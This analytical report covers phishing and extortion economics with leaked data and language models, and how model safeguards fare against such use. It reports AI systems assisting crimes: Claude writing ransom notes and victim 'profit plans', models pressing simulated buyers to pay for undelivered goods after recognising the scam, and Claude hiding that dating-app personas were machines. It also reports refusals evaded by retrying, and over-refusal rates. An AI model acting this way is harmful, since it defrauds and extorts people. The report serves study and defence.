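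The security company Malwarebytes collected these examples but could not tell whether the senders had the stolen records or had only read about the theft. It seems more likely that they had only read about it. Revolut has tens of millions of customers, so texts sent to only 680 of them would probably not have become public so quickly. None of the reported texts included any stolen information, although the thieves had identity documents and account statements that would have made the messages far more convincing.

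After a breach at Revolut in 2022, phishing texts reached customers within days. Help Net Security's *Revolut data breach* notes that the texts did not seem to target only the people affected. News of a breach helps even fraudsters who never see the data, because customers then expect to hear from their bank about a security problem. Protecting only the customers in the stolen file would therefore miss many of the people who receive phishing as a result of the breach.

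The accounts of the 2026 texts do not mention a language model. A sender could use one short text with a link for every customer, so having a model write it would have helped very little.

### Whether people in breaches are attacked more often

Individual cases cannot show whether people whose data has leaked receive more attacks than everyone else. Simoiu, Zand and colleagues investigated this with Gmail data in *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (2020). Between April and August 2020, Gmail identified about 1.2 billion emails as phishing or as carrying malware, sent to an average of 17 million users a week.

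The team checked which users' addresses appeared in a collection of more than four billion leaked logins. For each week, they estimated how appearing in it was related to a user's odds of receiving at least one attack, adjusting for country, age, device type, account security and how actively the person used Gmail. On average, users in the collection had 5.2 times the odds of other users. If 1% of comparable users outside the collection received an attack in a given week, about 5% of those in it would have.

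The estimate varied from week to week, with a standard deviation of 4.43, and was higher in weeks when phishing was more common than malicious attachments. Simoiu and colleagues think attackers may take addresses from leaks, and perhaps also use facts such as age or country to decide whom to write to.

Breaches probably explain only part of the difference, because people who register on many websites are more likely to be in a breach, and spammers can also find their addresses in other ways. The team could adjust for Gmail activity only by sorting users into four broad levels, which are a poor measure of how many websites a person has joined. Activity was strongly related to attacks, with the most active users having 5.18 times the odds of inactive ones.

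The data covers attacks that Gmail recognized, whether or not the recipient responded. Most of the phishing was sent in large mailings, with the top 10% of campaigns accounting for 76% of the emails. The result is good evidence that a leaked address attracts more attacks, but Simoiu and colleagues did not examine whether the messages contained personal facts, and an attacker can use a leaked file as a mailing list without quoting anything in it.

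### Passwords as proof of an invented threat

In 2018 and 2019, criminals sent large numbers of extortion emails that quoted leaked data. The sender typically claimed to have infected the recipient's device through a pornographic website and filmed them, and threatened to show the video to their friends and relatives unless the recipient paid in Bitcoin. There was no video, but many of the emails included a leaked password as evidence of the supposed break-in.

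Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, analysed 4.34 million of these emails that a spam filter had blocked. In the 15 largest groups of similar emails, about half the messages quoted a password. The team found 51% of a random sample of roughly 158,000 passwords that occurred only once in their data in 21 publicly available breaches. The rest may have come from other leaks. Because the recipients' addresses were hidden, the team could not check whether each password belonged to the email's intended recipient.

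A leaked password in a message shows only that the sender has seen a list containing it. A recipient who does not know about the leak may take it as proof that a stranger has broken into their computer.

The senders varied the price by language, asking for an average of $745 in English but $249 in Spanish, but they did not demand more when they had a password or phone number to quote. They also reused the same Bitcoin addresses in different versions of the email, so they apparently did not track which version earned more. The largest campaign used almost the same text with and without a password. If the senders had used separate Bitcoin addresses for those two versions, researchers could have compared the payments to see how much difference the password made.

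Paquet-Clouston and colleagues traced between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth at least $1.3 million, or about $577 each. They could not calculate what share of recipients paid, because they did not know how many emails got past other filters. To estimate the senders' costs, they assumed the senders rented a *botnet*, a network of infected computers, for $10,000 a month and used it to send 100 million emails a month. On that assumption, about one email in 470,000 led to a payment, but the income was nearly 12 times the cost of sending.

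These emails appeared about four years before ChatGPT. The criminals had already translated their threats into a dozen languages and added synonyms and deliberate spelling mistakes to get past spam filters. Current models could do this work faster and produce more natural variations, but the passwords would still come from leaked lists.

### Demands based on stolen files

Extortionists who really have damaging material must first find it in the data they stole. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in attacks on at least 17 organizations within about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal copied their files and threatened to publish them.

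Claude helped with the break-ins and extracted thousands of personal records from the stolen files, including identity numbers, bank details and medical information. It also analysed the organizations' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom notes it wrote gave exact financial figures and employee numbers, and threatened consequences under the regulations of each victim's industry. They typically demanded payment of between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin within two or three days.

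Claude also drew up what it called "profit plans" for each theft, with options to extort the organization, sell the data, or extort the people described in it. In an example Anthropic reconstructed, the plan proposed threatening an organization's largest donors with disclosure of their gifts and gave a range for how much to demand from each.

Anthropic labels the published plans and notes as simulations, so they illustrate what Claude wrote but are not its exact words. The company does not report that the criminal contacted any donors or patients, or that any of the organizations paid. The case therefore shows that a model can identify people in stolen files as possible extortion victims, but not that such threats succeed.

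It is also unclear how much the model improved the extortion. Criminal groups were already reading stolen files and adjusting ransoms to their victims' finances before they had language models. Anthropic compares the criminal's output to that of a whole team, which suggests that Claude mainly did reading and writing that would otherwise have required more people. This could help a criminal working alone a great deal, but the victim would receive much the same threat with or without the model.

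### What a model added to a template

Together, the cases include all four uses of a personal fact, but a model's involvement is documented in only one of them.

| Case | How the criminals used personal facts | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to Free customers | To make the sender seem genuine | None reported; a template was enough |
| Coinbase | To choose whom to contact and to make the caller seem genuine | None reported |
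| Theft from Revolut | To choose wealthy customers and threaten the bank with exposure | None reported |
| Texts to Revolut customers | At most to choose recipients | None reported |
| Emails quoting passwords | To support a false threat of exposure | None; a template was enough |
| Extortion of 17 organizations | To threaten exposure and choose the most effective arguments | Claude analysed files, set demands and wrote notes |

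A template works well when the useful facts are already in separate columns, as they were in the Free data and the password lists. The sender does not have to understand the facts or decide which ones matter. In an organization's files, the damaging fact may be a salary, a contract or a donation, and someone has to find it and work out why this particular victim would want to keep it secret. Claude did this for the extortionist, which a template could not have done.

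Stolen mailboxes and chatbot histories present the same problem as an organization's files. A model would probably be most useful to a criminal who wanted to use this kind of material to extort or deceive individuals. None of the cases here involved using a model this way against large numbers of people. The two cases with the most recipients, the Free and password emails, relied on a few facts that were easy to insert.

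Investigators of the other cases could not see any prompts, so they may have missed a model's contribution. They may also be less likely to notice campaigns in which a model writes each person a different message. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found extortion campaigns by grouping emails with similar endings, a method that would miss messages with little wording in common. Investigators could still connect such messages if they led to the same server or payment address. Onut and colleagues linked the 17 waves to one sender partly because all of them used the same server.

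## How cheap personalization changes who is worth attacking

Fraudsters who want money have a reason to personalize a message only if doing so brings in more than it costs. The expected profit from one target is

profit = *p* × *q* × *V* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the target clicks, *q* the chance that a click becomes a loss, *V* the sum the fraudster takes, and *c* the cost of the attempt. The chance *q* covers everything that has to happen after the click. Language models mainly lower *c*. Leaked data can raise *p* by making a message more believable, and can raise the average *V* by showing who has money.

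### Why fraudsters used to ignore most people

Most people who neglect basic security online still lose nothing in a given year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft explained this by the attackers' costs. He distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly grows with the number of people attacked, from non-scalable ones, which take effort for each person. A spammer can double a mailing for very little extra money, while a fraudster who researches each target has to do twice the work to reach twice as many people.

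In one spam campaign, the senders earned about $2,800 from 350 million emails. If they only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800, enough to pay for 386 hours of work at the minimum wage. Someone who spent an hour on each target could therefore reach 386 people for the same money, and would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person as the spammers earned per email to do equally well.

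Personalizing the spam itself would not have helped either. Each email earned $0.000008. Even if personalization had multiplied this by 4.5, as it did the success rate in an early phishing experiment, the senders could have spent only two or three thousandths of a cent more per email. A model-written email in Braunschweig cost three cents, about a thousand times as much. Personalization by a model makes sense only if a click is worth far more than it was to these senders.

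A fraudster who works on each target individually needs victims with more money than average. This strategy is profitable only if a few people hold most of the money and the fraudster can identify them. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, because a small number of very rich people pull the average up. Targeting anyone else individually seldom earned a fraudster enough to justify the time.

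Finding people worth attacking is also hard. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley calls a target viable if attacking them would make a profit. Let *d* be the share of viable people in the population, and *T* the share of attempts that must succeed to cover the costs. The attacker then needs a visible sign, such as an occupation or a postcode, that is at least *T*/*d* times as common among viable people as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is viable and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the sign has to be 500 times as common. Even after decades of medical research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

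The cost of research ruled out many attacks that seemed easy. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a pet's name, which may occasionally help someone get into a bank account. Finding the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable for the same reason. That classification was reasonable when a person had to look up every fact and write every email.

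### What a click costs now

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 personalized emails, $20 for web searches and $100 to rent a graphics processor for about 50 hours. Each email therefore cost about three cents. About 10.0% of the people sent one clicked, so each click cost about 30 cents.

The human expert spent seven minutes on each email, which cost $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. With a click rate of 24.2%, each click cost about $9.60, or 32 times as much as a click on a model's email.

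A sender could have had some of these clicks almost for free by sending everyone the same email, so the three cents bought only the extra clicks. Each extra click cost about 49 cents when measured against the published generic rate of 3.9%, and about 65 cents against the 5.3% among people with a web presence, which is the fairer comparison. If personalization multiplied clicks by only 1.25, the low end of the plausible range, an extra click would cost $1.50, still far below the expert's price.

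Leaked data would change these costs only slightly. A record from the Free customer file costs less than one cent at the price IBM's researchers gave. In Braunschweig, extracting facts from web pages and summarizing them took almost 60% of the computing time. A fraudster who had records that someone else had already joined could skip most of this work and all of the searches. Choosing a sender and writing the email would then cost about one cent, or two cents including the record.

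### What has to happen after the click

The average loss per victim at which an email breaks even depends heavily on *q*, which the experiments did not measure. Heiding and colleagues borrowed three values from online shopping, using the share of website visitors who become customers: 0.6% for property, 7.9% for food and drink, and a median of 2.35% across industries. The table adds a more pessimistic value of 0.1% and shows the break-even loss for each method.

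| Chance that a click becomes a loss | Model, counting all clicks | Model, counting only extra clicks | Human expert, counting all clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $300 | $650 | $9,600 |
| 0.6% | $50 | $110 | $1,600 |
| 2.35% | $13 | $28 | $410 |
| 7.9% | $4 | $8 | $120 |

At the median value, the expert needs victims who lose an average of at least $410, while the model needs only $28 to do better than a generic email. The main change for people of modest means is that someone with $200 in a current account, who was not worth seven minutes of an expert's time, may well be worth the three cents the model costs. But at 0.1%, personalization pays only if the average victim loses at least $650, and a generic email would be the better choice for most targets.

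The true value could lie outside this range. Shoppers want to buy something, whereas people who click on a phishing link may become suspicious when they see the page, or their bank may stop the payment. But a person who has already believed one lie may be more likely to believe the next.

Cheap emails also make it less important to choose targets well. Suppose a victim loses $136, an industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues used. To break even, the expert's emails must succeed once in every 58 attempts, and the model's once in about 4,500. If only one person in 10,000 is viable, the expert has to choose targets by a sign that is about 170 times as common among viable people as among others. With the model, the sign only has to be 2.2 times as common, so an age group or a postcode might be enough.

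These calculations assume that a click requires no further work from the fraudster. That may be true of a fake login page that collects passwords automatically, but many frauds need a long conversation with each victim. At a loss of $136 and a *q* of 2.35%, a click brings in $3.20 on average. If the fraudster spends ten minutes on each person who clicks, at $20 an hour, the labour costs $3.33 and the fraud loses money even when the emails are free.

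In advance-fee fraud, a stranger promises a fortune in return for a small payment. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that an absurd story helps the sender because most people delete the email and only the most gullible reply. A convincing personalized email would also attract many people who later have doubts, and the scammer would spend time on them for nothing. Such an email would suit this kind of fraud only if a model also carried on the conversation, so that the doubters took up little of the scammer's time.

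### An estimate of hourly profits

Heiding and colleagues used nearly the same formula, but calculated the profit per hour after subtracting what the fraudster could have earned in an ordinary job. They did this for the average American wage of $34.55 an hour and for a global average of $2.25.

| Chance that a click becomes a loss | Expert, American wage | Automated, American wage | Expert, global wage | Automated, global wage |
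|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | −$1.40 | $21.10 |
| 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $1.20 | $98.00 |
| 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | $9.40 | $341.90 |

They conclude that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. But the comparison is unfair to the experts. They count 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient, although the experts' click rate comes from a single email sent to all 24 people in the group. Divided among 24 recipients, the half hour is 75 seconds each. At the global wage and the median *q*, the experts' profit would then be about $80 an hour, not far below the automated system's $98.

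As Heiding and colleagues point out, a single email would be less effective on a group more varied than these university members, and someone would have to write a new one for each occupation. Their estimate therefore applies better to a fraudster with a mixed list of names than to one attacking a single university or company.

They also estimate how many targets a fraudster would need to recover the cost of building the system, which they put at $16,120 for 260 hours of programming. At the median *q*, the fraudster would need 9,878 targets, assuming that 54% of them click, as the volunteers did. If only 10% click, as in Braunschweig, and the costs stay the same, the number rises to about 69,000, and at a *q* of 0.6% the system never pays for itself. Current models can do much of the programming, so the building cost is probably lower now.

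Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money, which probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. They also expect profits to fall as people and companies adapt.

### What the existing data changes

Stealing the data now in circulation took money or effort, but other criminals can now copy it for free. Those copies would remain even if every company stopped collecting unnecessary data tomorrow. Collecting less would help only gradually, as the old facts went out of date and criminals found fewer new leaks to replace them.

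The existing data also weakens the argument about the dogs' names. A stolen mailbox or chatbot history may well contain the name of the owner's dog, along with the vet and the date of the next appointment. Instead of researching a million people, the fraudster can have a model search files that others have already collected.

Leaked data may help attackers more by showing them whom to target than by improving what they write. Suppose one adult in 20 has an account with a certain bank. A fraudster who impersonates the bank and emails people on a leaked customer list reaches 20 times as many customers as one who sends the same number of emails to random addresses. That is far more than the 1.8-fold gain from personalization in Braunschweig, and the gain from the list is the same with a generic message.

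A threat model for personalized fraud should therefore start from an attacker who already has a name, an address and a few private facts. The *uplift* from a language model is then how much more the attacker achieves with it than with a template filled in from the same file. No experiment has made this comparison, but suppose that a template with a correct account number gets 8% of recipients to click, and a model gets 10% for three cents more per email. Each extra click would cost $1.50. Comparing a model that has the data with a generic email would overstate the uplift, because the difference would include the effect of the data. Testing the model only with public facts could understate the uplift, if the model turns out to be much better than a template at using private ones.

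The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It separately prohibits doing this by exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Heiding and colleagues argue that automated phishing violates both rules. As they quote them, neither rule depends on whether the facts about the victim were leaked or public. But fraudsters are already breaking the law, so another prohibition is unlikely to have much effect on whom they consider worth attacking.

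### Delivery and cashing out

When writing an email costs three cents and the data for it less than one, the other steps of a fraud matter more. Delivery is still cheap if the emails get through. According to Heiding and colleagues, spam filters typically flag a new internet domain after about 100 emails, and a replacement costs about a dollar, so replacing domains adds about a cent per email.

Filters can hurt the fraudster more by deleting the emails, which the Braunschweig click rates don't account for. If a filter deleted nine out of ten emails, the click rate per email sent would fall from 10% to 1%. At four cents per email, including the domain, each click would then cost $4, and at the median *q* the average victim would have to lose $170 for the fraudster to break even.

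Getting money out of a bank account is probably a tighter limit. Banks can usually reverse a transfer once they discover the fraud, so thieves use *money mules*, people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form the bank cannot recall. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* explains that a mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. Thieves can steal far more passwords than they can find mules for, so stolen bank passwords have sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

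This limit can make personalization pointless. Suppose a gang has 50 mules and can use each one twice, which limits it to 100 thefts. At the median *q* and the Braunschweig click rates, it needs about 80,000 generic emails or 43,000 personalized ones. The generic emails cost one cent each to deliver, or about $800. The personalized ones cost four cents each, or about $1,700, so the gang would pay about twice as much for the same 100 thefts.

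With leaked account balances, however, the gang could use its mules on the 100 richest victims. A shortage of mules therefore makes data that helps choose victims more valuable, and better writing less valuable. Personalization would still be worthwhile if the gang had only a short list of addresses and needed as many responses as possible.

Cryptocurrency frauds like those against Coinbase customers don't need money mules, so each additional person deceived can add to the takings. Cheap personalization is therefore more dangerous here than in the theft of bank passwords.

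Competition could also reduce attackers' gains. Herley (2010) argues that when many attackers pursue the same thing, its value falls, as mass production lowers the value of ordinary goods. If thousands of fraudsters buy the same customer file and send each person a convincing email, they will steal more passwords but have the same number of money mules. Customers who receive several such emails a week may also become harder to fool. Fraudsters' profits could fall even as the public receives more phishing.

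### What criminals have done so far

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that phishing decreased by 8.6% from the first half of the year to the second. If cheap personalization were as profitable as some of these estimates suggest, we might have expected criminals to use models more for phishing.

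Guru and colleagues do not say whether this decrease is relative or in percentage points, and neither does Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), which summarizes the study. If 30% of the accounts had used Claude for phishing in the first half-year, the share would fall to 27.4% with a relative decrease and to 21.4% with a decrease in percentage points. A relative decrease seems more likely, because Guru and colleagues describe the other changes in this group as changes in "occurrences" and write "percentage points" elsewhere when they mean them.

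Anthropic interprets the decline as part of a shift from breaking into computer systems towards work inside them. The figures are weak evidence about consumer fraud, because they cover only accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on cyberattacks and that had enough detail to classify. A fraudster who only asked for letters to pensioners might not be among them. Others may have switched to different models, and the number of phishing emails worldwide could have risen over the same period.

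About 56% of the same accounts used Claude to collect data from compromised computers, and automated copying of data out of victims' systems increased by 6.2% between the two half-years. For now, models may be contributing more to the theft of personal data than to its use in persuasive messages.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56%. The score has no separate component for data the user already holds, so a stolen customer file affects it only if investigators know about the file and count it under the user's threat or the potential harm.

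Hackers often steal large amounts of data without using a language model. The theft from Odido took only a phone call and a fake login page. In September 2026, the Dutch police published a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's real voice and asked the public to help identify the speaker. Whittaker lists Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral among other victims of similar calls, and reports that the most successful hackers of this kind do not use AI.

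This is unsurprising given the formula. At the price of the Free data, Odido's six million customer records would sell for about $50,000, so a hacker could spend days preparing a single call and still make a profit. An employee with access to millions of records was worth targeting individually long before language models existed. Cheaper writing matters more for attacks on the customers whose records the hacker took, because each of them is worth very little to an attacker.

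Total losses would be the most direct evidence of a change, but the available figures are too broad. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crimes in 2025, according to an FBI figure cited in *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026). "AI-related" covers much more than personalized messages, presumably including cloned voices and fake videos. The FBI compiles its loss figures from complaints, and people who receive a well-written email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it. The total therefore includes losses unrelated to leaked data and probably misses many that are related to it.

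## What a model can refuse when the data is already in the prompt

A fraudster who wants a model to write emails for three cents each has to give it the stolen record. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer has a chance to stop the request. Investigators may later trace a fraud across many accounts, but the quickest safeguards check only the current request or conversation.

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual safeguards to Reuters in an investigation that Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. A filter checks the request before it reaches the model. Developers also use many examples of harmful requests to train the model to decline them, a process called refusal training. Another filter checks the answer before the user sees it. These filters are often classifiers, separate programs that estimate whether a text breaks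 a rule and then flag or block it.

A company that offers a model to the public can also write safety rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the user's messages. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that such rules on its chat website made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than without a system prompt. But customers who connect their own software to a model usually write the system prompt themselves, so the rules apply only if they include them.

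### Refusing to reveal and refusing to deceive

Many privacy safeguards limit what a model discloses. If someone asks for a private person's home address, the model should decline, even if the address was in its training data. These safeguards don't help when a user pastes the address into the prompt, because the user already has it.

Most letters that businesses send include personal data such as a name and an order number, so developers who forbade a model to repeat personal data from a prompt would make it useless for writing them. The model would instead have to refuse to use the data for deception, which means judging what the user intends to do with the letter.

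Heiding and Lermen argue that nobody can generally infer the intention behind a message from its content, because malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. They were writing about filters that protect recipients, but a model writing for the sender has much the same problem. The model also can't tell from a customer record alone whether it was stolen, because a row stolen from a shop's database is an exact copy of the row that the shop's own staff use.

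### One notice and two possible senders

Suppose a user pastes in the record of a customer called Anna Berg, with her address, an order number and the date a shop delivered her washing machine. The user asks for a short, friendly email telling her that the manufacturer will replace a faulty door seal for free and that she can book a visit through a link.

If the user works for the shop and the seal really is faulty, the message is a useful safety notice. If the user bought the shop's customer file from a criminal and controls the page behind the link, it is spear phishing. The prompt is the same in both cases, which differ in where the record came from, whether the fault exists and who runs the web page. Adding a sentence that says the user works for the shop would not help the model tell the cases apart, because a fraudster could add it too.

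Even a better classifier could not separate fraudulent requests from honest ones with the same wording, because it gives identical texts identical scores and so would block the same share of each. It can do better only where fraudsters tend to write differently, for example by asking for more urgent letters. Even then, banks, tax advisers and debt collectors have honest reasons to send urgent letters.

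A model with web search could check whether the manufacturer has announced a fault and whether the link leads to the shop's website. It can also ask the user what the text is for. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise such questions earlier than the previous version, sometimes before starting work. Asking would catch careless fraudsters but not those who have a false answer ready.

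The model could also write an email that serves the shop nearly as well but is much less useful to a fraudster. The email could leave out the link and tell Anna Berg to book through her usual account or call the number on her receipt. But the user can edit the email before sending it. One recent experiment found that this kind of change works better when the model itself talks to the victim.

### What the refusal tests found

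Researchers have mostly tested requests that are easier to recognize than the washing-machine notice. In 2025 Heiding and Lermen sent six models 40 requests each, of four kinds, for messages aimed at older people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick each complied at least 70% of the time with one or more of the four kinds.

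One kind of request stated no criminal purpose, such as a request for a message from a grandchild who urgently needs money. Heiding and Lermen counted every message written for these requests as a failure of the safeguards. That is debatable, since a real grandchild who has lost their wallet might ask for the same text.

In the related investigation that Carrier Management reprinted, Reuters reporters tested chatbots from the same six companies and often persisted after a refusal. The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters openly said they wanted to defraud older people, but all six eventually wrote deceptive emails, including ChatGPT with GPT-5, one of the two least compliant models in the other test. Sometimes a chatbot refused a request in one session and wrote the email in another. Google said it had added safeguards to Gemini after hearing the results.

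The gap between the two tests suggests that refusal rates from single attempts overstate the protection. If a model refuses 70% of the time, and the attempts are independent, someone who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer.

In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) gave each of 40 models five prompts asking for a copy of a real website. They report in their results that two models refused, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3, but write in their description of the method that none did. The token counts support the results section, at least for Opus 4.5, which used about 520 tokens while most others used hundreds of thousands. Many other models, including all five versions of Llama, also failed to produce a single working site. The Llama models mostly described how to write the code instead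 of creating the files, and Malloy and Tegawende think the unsuccessful models probably could not work properly with the programming software. These failures are therefore weak evidence about the models' safeguards.

The most recent results come from *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), which tested ten models in November 2026 on a common marketplace fraud. A seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire instructed each model to play the seller and get the buyer to pay. The instructions never used the word "scam" and apparently did not say whether the furniture existed. Each model held 120 conversations with a simulated buyer, which it also played. In the conversations missing from the table below, the buyer left or the two sides settled nothing.

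| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 89 | 12 |
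| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |

Overall, the buyer paid in advance in 61% of the conversations. Grok 4.7 refused every time and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never did. Their predecessors showed roughly the reverse pattern in Heiding and Lermen's test. The tasks were too different to show that either company changed its approach, but a model's record on one kind of fraud is clearly a poor predictor of its record on another.

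Refusal counts alone would also make Claude Opus 5.5 look much less safe than it was. It seldom refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed to let the buyer pay only when the furniture arrived. Those terms leave a fraudulent seller with nothing, at little loss to an honest one. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same concession almost only to buyers who said they did not want to send money to strangers, and more trusting buyers usually paid.

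Models sometimes continued after recognizing a possible scam. In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or written reasoning identified one, yet in 133 of these the buyer still paid in advance. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". But a model cannot deliver furniture, so whether anything arrives depends on the person who gave the instructions, whatever the model intends. *GuardPhish* (2026) found a similar gap in older open-weight models, several of which were good at labelling requests as phishing but still wrote the phishing text.

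These payment rates don't apply to human buyers, and the sellers received no personal data. None of the tests gave a model a realistic customer record and a request as ordinary as the washing-machine notice. The published refusal rates therefore come from easier cases than this one, which matters most for leaked data.

### Filters and the honest messages they block

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three freely available safety filters on 1,750 prompts for spear-phishing emails. GPT-4, now an old model, had written the email for 82% of the prompts. LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard caught 0%, 12.1% and 19.2% of them. The filters caught 92.7%, 84.3% and 96.0% after the team gave them a policy describing this kind of attack.

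Much of the initial failure came from the filters' vague instructions. But the policy listed warning signs such as extracting personal details from social media and imitating someone's writing style, and a fraudster who already has a customer file doesn't need to ask for either. The detection rates also cover only malicious prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The team also trained its own classifier, which caught 96% of malicious prompts in a held-out test and blocked none of about 200 harmless ones. The harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from phishing because the team based them on office emails from the energy company Enron. Only 7% of the Enron emails used emotional pressure and 28% were personalized, compared with about 92% and 85% of the phishing emails. Appointment reminders, fundraising letters and payment notices would look much more like phishing.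 Even for office email, 200 prompts are too few to show that the classifier rarely blocks harmless requests, since one that wrongly blocks 1% of them would block none of 200 about 13% of the time.

Because honest requests vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, a classifier that wrongly blocks only 1% of honest requests can still stop more honest messages than fraudulent ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests for customer messages in a day, 1,000 of them from fraudsters. If the classifier catches 96% of fraud, it would stop 960 fraudulent messages and 9,990 honest ones, or about ten honest messages for every fraudulent one. If only 100 requests were fraudulent, the ratio would be about 104 to one.

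The cost of refusing an honest user depends on what they do next. If they spend five minutes writing the message themselves, at $20 an hour, ten refusals cost about $17. A personalized phishing email that 10% of recipients click on, with a 2.35% chance that a click leads to a loss of $136, costs each recipient about 32 cents on average. By this rough measure, the filter would do more harm than good unless victims lost an average of about $7,400. The filter would be worthwhile against frauds that target wealthy cryptocurrency owners, or if one request produced a template for thousands of recipients. It would be worth even less if the blocked fraudsters simply turned to another model.

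Measured rates of over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several recent models, which refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests, and 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, another difficult set. Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% before the model could finish an answer, and the model itself refused 6.2%. Most of these errors came from the classifier, so they would remain even if Anthropic trained the model to refuse less.

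Models can refuse harmless requests far more often on subjects that developers consider especially dangerous. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused to help with harmless biology questions in 55 of 60 attempts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long assignments, after flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Developers may accept such high refusal rates to prevent a biological attack, but probably not to stop a fake delivery notice.

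According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to refuse too little. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Reuters that the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

Anthropic concludes that in advanced biology, a classifier that cannot reliably identify the user's intent cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harm. The company proposes to offer the riskiest capabilities only to users it has checked. Doing the same for customer letters would mean checking every dentist and plumber who wants help with an appointment reminder.

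### A deception outside the conversation

Refusals work best when the purpose of a request is clear. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building phishing pages and spyware. The safeguards were less consistent when the same user requested smaller tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Even the complete conversations looked harmless in a network of dating apps that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. A Chinese studio had used Claude to build more than 20 apps and write messages for invented people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked to at least 25,000 real people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 for each real person.

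The studio advertised the apps as fully human and charged users to keep matching and chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps would seem genuine.

The system prompt resembled that of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. A character who flirts and avoids video calls is harmless in an app whose users know they are talking to a machine. The fraud was in the advertising and the charges, which did not appear in any exchange. In a few cases, including some where users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified harm, but Claude still answered in character.

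The studio also instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated. Whatever the studio's purpose, this instruction would have conflicted with a firm rule that a model must admit to being a machine whenever a user sincerely asks. Honest companion apps would lose little under such a rule because their users already know they are talking to a machine. However, the rule would have protected only the users who asked.

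Anthropic does not report that the studio used leaked data. If the studio had added stolen facts about its users to the prompts, those facts would probably have looked like the details any dating app collects.

### Whether a provider could recognize leaked records

A request may not reveal where a record came from, so a provider might try to recognize the record itself. The provider could compute short codes, called fingerprints, from details in known breaches, such as an email address and an order number, and compare them with the personal data in each prompt. There appears to be no published proposal or trial of such a system for language models, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise.

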